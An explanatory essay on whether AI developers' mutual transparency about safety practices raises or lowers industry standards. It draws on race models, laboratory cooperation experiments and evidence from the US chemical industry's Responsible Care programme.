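# Does mutual transparency about safety practices among AI developers raise or lower standards?

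## The question, and three ways it could turn out

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete for customers, staff and investment, and each decides how much effort to spend on limiting the harm its systems could do. A developer's safety practices are the steps it takes to limit that harm, such as testing models before release, building safeguards against misuse, protecting its systems from theft and responding to incidents. Developers increasingly see these practices at rival companies through public documents and private exchanges. Mutual transparency means that competing developers can see one another's safety practices, whether or not the public can. It could plausibly raise the industry's standards or lower them, and people who have worked at the same companies disagree about which.

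*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, made an early case for the hopeful answer. It described safety as a collective action problem in which all companies would be better off if they all took proper care, but each expects to lose ground if it takes care while the others rush. Each company compares the results it expects from being careful and from cutting corners, and both depend on how likely it thinks its rivals are to be careful. Evidence that a rival is careful raises that estimate, which in most situations makes being careful more attractive. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), listed ways to supply this evidence. A company can show what resources it puts into safety, publicly commit to a high standard, or work with rivals on shared safety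 benchmarks. Trust can then build on itself, though a loss of trust can spread in the same way.

Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that the argument does not hold in anti-coordination games, where each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. In such a game, a company that grows surer of its rival's caution has less reason to be cautious itself. Much of the dispute over transparency is in effect about whether AI safety works this way.

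Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a strategy on the hopeful answer, which it calls a "race to the top". Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes several ways this can work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Rivals can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and by Amodei's account those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei concedes that a careful company influences others more when it is in the lead, but that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

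There is some evidence for the strategy. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. In a review of how the policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since done so. This sequence fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's policy caused the others, because governments were also pressing for such documents. The evidence also concerns only the publishing of policies, which is easier to copy than the work behind them.

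Critics doubt how far one developer's high standards will raise those of others. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) worries that belief in the company's good intentions makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), the letter also argues that demonstrating high standards may do little to influence rival companies without trust and cooperation between them. Even if pressure improves most developers, it may not improve all of them, and for some harms one careless developer is enough. Rivals can also copy a developer that lowers its standards. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, GovAI feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their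 own commitments.

### Four choices in any arrangement

People who argue about transparency often have different arrangements in mind. Four choices account for most of the differences.

- Who sees the practices: other developers, a regulator, or the public. The audience determines what kind of pressure is possible. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the US chemical industry, note that revealing a firm's poor relative performance embarrasses it even in a closed meeting of chief executives. Customers who never hear of the meeting cannot add to the pressure.
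- What they see. An input measure is a record of what a firm does, such as its procedures and policies, while an outcome measure is a record of what results, such as emissions, deaths or failures. For an AI developer, the hours its staff spent testing a model are an input, and the rate at which the model's safeguards fail in use is an outcome. Even inputs are often out of sight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to several ways of protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers use them. Detection of insider threats is one.
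- Who verifies it: the firm itself, its competitors, or an informed outsider, meaning a body independent of the industry that can check a firm's performance and act on what it finds. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a summary of Andrew King's research, impartial evaluation appears to be a necessary attribute of programmes that work, and the more successful ones often bring in third parties to do it.
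- What follows from a bad showing. The answer may be nothing at all, or it may be embarrassment, lost customers, expulsion from a programme or an order from a regulator. Competitors cannot freely choose the harsher options, since competition law often restricts the penalties they may impose on one another, as King and Lenox point out.

These choices interact. US nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body. Askell and colleagues observe that experts generally rate this body above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of safety and environmental codes. They suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the body's programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

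A developer can reveal its safety practices without revealing its capabilities, meaning what its models can do and how it achieved that. The two kinds of disclosure may well have opposite effects. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged openness about safety measures plausibly good, but thought that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition. In a tight enough race, a developer that delays at all for safety can no longer win. Sometimes the same disclosure reveals both kinds of information. If a developer publishes a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, rivals learn how carefully it tests and something about how much biology the model knows.

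### Three predictions

The first prediction is that developers' practices will converge, and in the hopeful version the weaker ones move up toward the best. King and Lenox collect the mechanisms that scholars have proposed. Firms learn from one another what works. Their peers shame them, or outsiders do once the facts are public. Over time, managers may come to hold the group's norms as their own and follow them without pressure. The recruits and customers Amodei describes add pressure from the market.

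A firm that learns of a rival's safety practice will copy it without outside pressure only if the practice also benefits the firm. A technique that makes a model more reliable does, since customers want reliable models. A three-month delay before release probably doesn't, and a rival that sees the delay may use that time to get ahead.

Standards can also converge downward or toward the middle. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game about an AI race in which players responded in kind to their opponent's earlier unsafe choices, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Transparency would show players like these when a rival had been unsafe, and they would then be less careful themselves.

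Free-riding, the second prediction, means benefiting from others' safety efforts without matching them. One such benefit is the industry's reputation, which firms share because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart, so one firm's accident can damage it for all. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King review older research on stock prices that shows how strong this effect can be. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of a group of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. In their own data on the US chemical industry, Barnett and King found that accidents at one firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up a programme to regulate itself.

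A shared reputation gives careful firms a reason to help careless ones improve, but it also gives a firm that spends nothing on safety part of the public trust its competitors earned. The temptation to free-ride grows with the cost of safety work, and competition raises that cost. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter the race. Transparency can make free-riding more tempting by showing a firm that others are already dealing with the problem. Even then, King and Lenox explain, a very large firm such as Du Pont may have so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it pays for improvement whatever the others do. The industry would then have a few diligent leaders and many firms that do little.

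The third prediction is shielding, in which membership or disclosure protects a weak performer by making it look like the strong ones. Unlike a free rider, which can stay outside a programme and say nothing, a shielded firm has to join. Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common code removes many of those differences and creates what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Membership also works like insurance, because after an accident a member can point to the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. The firms most likely to cause accidents have the most reason to want that insurance, so they are drawn to join, which economists call adverse selection. Once inside, a firm may adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts, which is a form of moral hazard.

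All of this depends on outsiders being unable to judge members' real performance, so the remedy is an outsider who knows enough to judge it. The same inability explains how more disclosure can leave people knowing less. If a dozen developers publish safety frameworks with the same headings, a reader may find it harder to pick out the careless one than when only the careful ones published anything. This account fits a pattern that Barnett and King note in earlier research. Scholars found no evidence that members of several important self-regulatory programmes had curbed their harmful practices, yet the programmes still benefited firms in the industry.

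### What data would tell them apart

An industry's average safety record alone cannot show whether transparency raised or lowered standards, because a few excellent firms can raise the average while the worst do not improve. The spread between firms also matters, as does the record of the weakest firm, especially where one failure could be catastrophic. A fourth measure is how members of a transparency arrangement compare with similar firms outside it.

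| Prediction | Average | Spread | Weakest performer | Members against similar non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence upward | Rises | Narrows | Improves most | Members improve faster |
| Convergence downward | Falls | Narrows | Changes little | Members get worse |
| Free-riding | Changes little, or rises through a few leaders | Stays wide or grows | Does not improve | Members do better if free riders stay outside; little difference if they join |
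| Shielding | Rises on input measures only | Narrows on input measures only | Does not improve on outcomes | Weak members do no better on outcomes, or do worse |

Input measures alone cannot distinguish shielding from upward convergence, because in both cases the weakest firms adopt the policies of the strongest. Finding out whether anything else changed requires measuring outcomes.

The average may also rise for reasons unrelated to transparency. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, the methods that make a model behave as its developer intends. If that is right, standards could rise even among developers that knew nothing about one another's safety work. Comparing members with non-members is meant to address this problem, since both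 groups face the same market.

Self-selection can distort that comparison, because firms choose whether to join and those that join may already differ from the rest. Suppose the plants in a pollution programme each released 100 tonnes a year when they joined and 80 tonnes five years later, while the average plant outside went from 60 tonnes to 55. The members are still dirtier, so a raw comparison makes the programme look harmful. They also cut their releases by 20 per cent, against about 8 per cent outside, so a comparison of trends makes it look effective. But if some of the outside plants had also started at 100 tonnes and came down to 78, comparing the members with those plants would show no benefit from joining.

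The bias can run in either direction. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes research on four trade-association programmes. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of them, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Lenox suspects that the threat of expulsion explains the difference, because the programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members who did not comply.

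That research could draw on more than 4,000 firms. Only about a dozen AI developers have safety frameworks, so one company's change of policy can move the average. A suitable comparison group is also hard to find, because even a developer that publishes nothing can read what its rivals publish.

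## What race models and laboratory experiments predict

A dozen developers are too few to settle the question with data, so researchers also reason from games, which are simplified situations where they can calculate each player's best choice. Two small games show why people disagree about transparency. In both, two developers each choose high or low safety at the same time. The numbers measure how much each developer values the result, including its profit and its own share of any harm.

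| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose high safety | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both choose low safety | 1 each | 2 each |
| One chooses low, the other high | 4 for low, 0 for high | 3 for low, 0 for high |

### Threats and reassurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff from low safety whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 against a careful rival, and 1 rather than 0 against a careless one. If the developers play only once, both choose low safety and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had chosen high safety. Transparency does not help, because a developer that knew its rival was careful would still choose low safety.

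Repetition changes this if the developers can see each other's choices. Suppose each chooses high safety until it sees the other choose low, and then chooses low forever. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight a developer gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Staying with high safety yields 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − d). Switching to low yields 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Staying with high safety is therefore at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d, or d ≥ 1/3.

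This assumes that the rival notices by the next round. If detection takes k rounds, the careless developer collects 4 in each of those rounds before its payoff drops to 1, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 1/3. A developer with a d of 0.9 would stay careful even if detection took ten rounds, but with a d of 0.7 the limit is three. If the rival never finds out, the threat has no effect. A developer that expects the race to end soon also has a low d, since the later rounds may never happen. If it thinks a decisive lead is a round or two away, even instant detection may not restrain it.

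Repetition makes high safety possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to be careless forever, carelessness is the best response for both. Developers in this game also punish each other by lowering their own safety, so if one slips and the other retaliates, the public faces two careless developers instead of one.

In the assurance game, a developer can choose high safety without being threatened. It prefers to be careful if its rival is, because that pays 4 rather than 3, and it holds back only for fear of being careful alone. If p is the probability it assigns to its rival choosing high safety, then high safety is worth 4p on average and low safety is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. High safety is the better choice when p exceeds 2/3. This puts numbers on the reasoning of Askell and colleagues. Convincing evidence that a rival is careful might raise p from 0.6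 to 0.8, which would move the developer from low safety to high. News that the rival skipped a test might lower p from 0.7 to 0.6, which would move it from high safety to low.

Real developers could face either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, while further progress risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. The paper cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered "I think so",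 and Amodei agreed. Those are the preferences of the assurance game, although an executive risks little by stating them.

Slow detection is harmful in this model too. If a firm that stops has to wait a long time before its rival notices, it falls behind while the danger continues, so both firms may race until disaster arrives. With fast enough detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium (a set of strategies where no firm gains by changing only its own). More transparency is not always better, though. When each firm has only moderate trust that the other is the kind that would ever stop, somewhat faster detection means a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first, and if both wait, neither stops early. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

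### Seeing how capable a rival is

An older model gave a more discouraging answer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which the winner's safety level determines whether the result is a success or a disaster. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability x, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners.
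- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first. With probability s the AI works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

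Armstrong and his co-authors compare three conditions, which are simplest to follow with two teams.

Suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of the rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(2e).

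If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team of capability x beats its rival with probability x/µ, so cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by εx/µ through the added risk of disaster. The cut also raises its chance of winning by ε/(µ(1 − s′)), where s′ is the rate at which safety increases with capability. More capable teams choose more safety, which brings the teams' scores closer together and makes a small cut more effective. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives se = x(1 − s′), so s = x/(1 + e). The winner's capability averages 2µ/3, so the risk of disaster is 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)).

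In the final case, both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e. The average gap is µ/3, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(3e).

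These expressions hold while µ is fairly small. When µ is above certain values, some teams choose complete safety, and the formulas change. Putting numbers into the full formulas gives the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity and importance of skill | Neither capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
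| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing about its position might be well ahead, and cutting corners would then only add risk to a race it was going to win anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners, because it rarely wins otherwise. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, even between two strong teams. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close, which is why full knowledge is less safe than private knowledge when µ is high.

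However, complete ignorance is hardly an option now, because developers constantly measure their own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. For today's developers, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table, and either column can have the higher risk. With moderate enmity and a moderate role for skill, showing everyone's capability reduces the risk.

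More importantly, the only information teams can receive in this model is about capability. They don't see each other's safety levels in any of the three conditions, so the result is no argument against disclosing safety practices. It does suggest, however, that disclosing them could also reveal capability. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so a rival that can see the team's progress, and then learns its safety level, can add the two to get its capability. For example, a developer that reaches the frontier and discloses that it tested carefully also reveals that it could have gone faster.

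The race also involves no luck, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a lottery in which a higher score improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness is the paper's term for how strongly the lottery favours the higher score. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so countries (the players in this version) take more care. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because a country that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. When decisiveness and enmity are high, public knowledge is more dangerous, because countries that see they are nearly level cut safety sharply.

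In one of their simulations, the ranking flips when decisiveness reaches 6. At that level, a lead equal to a tenth of the range of safety levels gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as they near the end, so openness about capabilities would be wise early and risky later. They also find that risk rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer. This version of the model probably describes AI better than one in which only the winner's precautions matter, since several companies release powerful systems.

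The historical examples are suggestive, but they were chosen to illustrate the model. In the late 1950s the United States believed Soviet boasts about missile production and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, however, was a credible demonstration of capability, and it started a race.

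The results above assume that each side chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and reach a more favorable conclusion about letting firms see each other's capabilities. Safety research in their model advances at a fixed pace, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to disaster. Each firm may hold back because it expects its rival to start racing as soon as the rival sees that it has stopped holding back.

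If firms see each other's models only at deployment, a firm can race in secret until then. It keeps its lead even after its rival responds, so delay does more harm here than in the small repeated game, where a careless developer gains only until the rival notices. When risk is low, firms cannot sustain restraint however short the delay. When risk is moderate, they can sustain it if the delay is short enough, and when risk is high, they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as the testing organisation METR could shorten the delay by working inside a company and tracking its models before release.

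A developer that sees a rival's capability therefore learns two things. The first is how tempting it is to cut corners now, which is the effect in the single-choice models. The second is that others will notice if it speeds up, which matters only if they have time to respond.

### Warnings that rivals can read

Most race models treat what each side can see as fixed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) instead models the choice to disclose a safety finding. Its motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

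In the model, a laboratory that has verified a hazard can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident. A rival also learns from it that the hazard is real, which makes rushing riskier, but also that the laboratory may be advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. If the hazard is a strong enough sign of progress, the rival sometimes speeds up. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival tries to catch up, so they stay silent more often than other laboratories with the same evidence.

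In Ding's example, an outside body rewards laboratories for reporting hazards. With a moderate reward, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories that find a hazard publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. The chance of an accident still falls slightly, by 0.024 percentage points. With a larger reward, the shares that publish rise to 33 and 50 per cent, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the chance of an accident increases by 0.077 percentage points. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. A laboratory then publishes only to prevent an accident that would also harm it, so it does not publish when the rival's response would cancel the benefit.

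The example also includes a confidential channel, which reaches fewer defenders but which the rival cannot see. When this channel is added to the moderate reward, the rival responds to 8 per cent of public warnings instead of 61, and the fall in accident risk is more than six times as large. These percentages depend on made-up inputs, and Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Still, the possibility that rivals will respond to public warnings is a real problem for mutual transparency. It may be best to share information about specific dangers with the people who can fix them, but not with competitors.

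### What people do when they can see each other

Unlike the players in these models, real people don't calculate perfectly. Experimenters have tested similar games on people for decades, varying what the players learn about one another. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined the results of 89 studies with about 6,900 participants in total. In 71 of the studies, people played a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. In the other 18, people acted as firms setting prices or quantities, where cooperating means colluding against customers.

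Showing players what each of the others had chosen tended to increase cooperation, while showing them what each had earned reduced it by more. In the public goods games, players contributed about 40 per cent of their money on average. Contributions were about 6 percentage points higher when players saw individual choices and about 12 points lower when they saw individual earnings. Both effects became statistically clear only once the analysis allowed for how much a contribution paid back. In the market games, collusion was also higher when players saw individual choices and lower when they saw individual earnings.

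Letting players see each other's choices helps cooperation because it exposes cheating and because some people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they see that others do. Some developers' safety policies follow the same logic, with promises that depend on what rivals do. When earnings are visible, everyone can see that the person who contributed least made the most money. If players copy the top earner, cooperation declines. Fiala and Suetens could not distinguish this explanation from others, such as players becoming more focused on money. But earnings information had no significant effect in the first round, before players had seen any results, which is consistent with copying.

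The earnings result is the more reliable of the two. It held when they excluded the experiments designed to test the effect of feedback, a check for bias from journals' preference for striking results. They describe the effects of showing choices as less robust.

In these terms, an AI developer's safety practices are choices, and its revenue and market share are earnings. Developers already know a good deal about their rivals' commercial performance, and no disclosure scheme will change that. They therefore start from the less favourable condition, in which everyone can see whether careless developers are winning. If the two effects simply add up, as the analysis assumes, making safety practices visible should still help, though it may only partly offset the damage from visible earnings.

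In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played companies in a technology race. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money each round, but also a growing chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. When players were level in the race and had just chosen safely, their odds of making an unsafe choice nearly doubled if their rival had just made one. A rival's safe choice also made players more likely to switch from unsafe to safe.

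This looks like conditional cooperation, but the researchers found the pattern only after both of their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Every player could see the rival's choices and progress throughout, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if this information had been hidden.

### From players to companies

Some features of the experiments carry over to AI quite well. The groups in the combined studies averaged between four and six players, about the number of companies at the frontier. Companies may be even more inclined than the players to copy the top earner, because investors and boards compare them with their most profitable rival.

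The differences are larger, and several of them make cooperation harder. All the players in the combined studies had the same resources and faced the same payoffs. Developers differ in both, and a company that is far ahead can take precautions that would put a smaller one out of business. The experiments ended after a number of rounds known to the players, so nobody could win a permanent advantage halfway through. The stakes were small sums of money. Contributing to the pot also brought a guaranteed, visible benefit, while a safety measure may reduce the chance of a disaster that probably would not have happened that year anyway. Players who see no return from their own or others' precautions would probably give up sooner.

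Communication could reverse the effect of showing earnings. The combined studies all barred players from talking, whereas companies can talk within limits set by competition law. Fiala and Suetens mention one market experiment in which players could talk and agree on what to do, and showing earnings there led to more collusion. The direction of an effect that held across dozens of studies may therefore depend on players being unable to talk. The size of the effects is even less likely to apply to real developers.

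A deeper limitation of both the experiments and the models is that no player can look careful while being careless. Laboratory players see each other's choices correctly because a computer reports them. Ding's warnings are verified, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models may learn of a rival's move late but never learn anything false. These games can therefore explain why standards might converge or why some developers might free-ride, but they leave out shielding. Evidence on shielding has to come from industries in which real firms reported on themselves.

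## Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

For much of the 1990s, American chemical companies graded themselves each year against a shared code of good practice. A federal database also recorded how much toxic material their plants released, so researchers could check whether the firms that had signed the code polluted less. Few other industries have such outcome data.

The Responsible Care code was a response to a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people in December 1984 and injured many thousands more. Barnett and King report that American managers found insurers and journalists now treating every chemical company as if it could have a similar accident. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that another firm's accident would hurt his own, however well his firm performed. In polls cited by King and Lenox, favourable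 opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. The association had about 180 member firms, which produced most of the industry's output. They had to adopt the programme to remain members.

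### What members agreed to

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They set standards only for inputs. A firm had to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but it chose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

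Each year a firm assessed its own progress and sent the association the assessment, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to verify it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by 2000, when King and Lenox published their study.

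Members could see little of one another's progress. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant who added up the results knew how each firm was doing. In 1996 the association's board began giving the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, which urged those firms to do more. The board did not decide until June 2000 to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send everyone the ranking.

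Firms also had less formal ways to see each other's practices from early on. The association held thousands of meetings and workshops where managers compared methods, and chief executives of leading firms pressed their slower counterparts at regional gatherings. The federal Toxics Release Inventory had also published emissions from members' and non-members' plants since 1987. Comparing the two groups therefore shows what a shared code, self-assessment and peer pressure add when pollution figures are already public, not what happens when hidden pollution becomes visible.

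### Peer pressure or a smoke screen

King and Lenox tested two opposite predictions. One was that peer pressure, shared norms and the exchange of good methods would work without formal penalties, so members would cut pollution faster than non-members. The dirtiest members would improve most, because they had the most to learn and did the most damage to the industry's reputation.

If the code instead worked as a "smoke screen" for poor performers, dirty firms would be especially keen to join. After joining, they would improve more slowly than nonmembers, which could not use the code to deflect scrutiny.

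King and Lenox compare this to the market for used cars, where buyers cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon". In the standard account, buyers offer only an average price, so owners of sound cars stop selling. The equivalent here would be clean firms leaving the association because membership no longer set them apart.

To test these predictions, they assembled data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, they weighted each pound of pollution by the inverse of the federal threshold for reporting an accidental spill of that chemical. The threshold is one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for fairly benign ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

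Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector and year, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions expected from a plant with s employees:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

They subtracted this from the plant's actual weighted emissions and put the result on a standard scale. A positive score means the plant pollutes more than others of its size in its sector. Because the comparison is redone each year, a plant can improve its score only by doing better relative to its peers.

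Dirtier firms joined more often. In 1990 members had worse scores than non-members and tended to work in dirtier sectors. But members were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The programme seems to have attracted both firms that wanted to repair that reputation and firms that wanted to hide behind membership. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms left or that dirty ones later rushed to join, so the membership had not unravelled like a market for lemons, at least by 1996.

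In the main model, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year against a standard deviation of about 0.4 in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which remove every lasting difference between firms, measured or not.

That result is too imprecise to show that the programme had no effect. With fixed effects, only the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 provide information about the effect of membership. The estimated gap between firms grew to 0.070, but its standard error nearly tripled. When King and Lenox compared individual facilities instead, the gap shrank to 0.009. They concluded that the evidence for harm was weak, but were more confident that the programme had not helped members improve faster.

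A comparison of the years before and after 1990 showed a clearer gap between members and non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2. At the facility level, members' improvement sped up about half as much as non-members'. This difference remained significant with fixed effects.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure toward companies outside it. If so, it raised standards mainly among non-members. The newly published emissions data could also have pushed non-members to improve, though that would not explain why members responded less. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more completely, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

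The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the study, so that total alone would have made the programme look like a success.

The members' average also hides large differences among them. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that many members were doing next to nothing, cancelling out the efforts of companies such as DuPont. Lenox later sorted the industry into leaders, which join and improve; laggards, which join without improving; free riders, which do neither; and loners, which improve on their own. A clean firm might prefer to be a loner if joining would associate it with the laggards.

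Nash summarises interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms, which found a similar range. Some managers said the code had changed little except their paperwork, while others called it a new way of thinking. But nearly all the firms had become more involved with their local communities, and all 16 had begun auditing the companies that transported their chemicals. The code affected how members treated outsiders more consistently than how they ran their own plants.

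### Allowing for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the bias that arises because firms choose whether to join. They also questioned King and Lenox's data, particularly a measure of yearly production changes that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

They solved this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on the pollution being measured. Suppose local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the required work anyway. Since a company joins as a whole, Dow's plant in Louisiana is now more likely to be in the programme too, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Researchers can estimate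 the effect of membership itself by comparing plants whose chance of membership differs for reasons like this.

This works only if cleaning up the New Jersey plant doesn't directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner, as it could if Dow installed the same new equipment at both. It also can't be used for firms with a single plant, so the researchers used other instruments for the full sample. One was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, presumably for lobbying and other services. Statistical tests found no sign that the instruments were invalid, though such tests cannot prove that they are valid.

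An early draft of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. When instrumental variables were used to correct for which firms joined, the gap fell to between 3 and 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, so much of the original gap seems to reflect which firms joined. Some versions of the analysis estimated the effect separately for different periods, and in these membership raised pollution by 7 to 9 per cent. At the favourable end of the main estimate's range, membership reduced pollution by only 2 per cent.

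The version published in 2013 reached a harsher conclusion. Using data on 3,278 plants, it estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The estimate for pollution per employee was similar, at 15.1 per cent.

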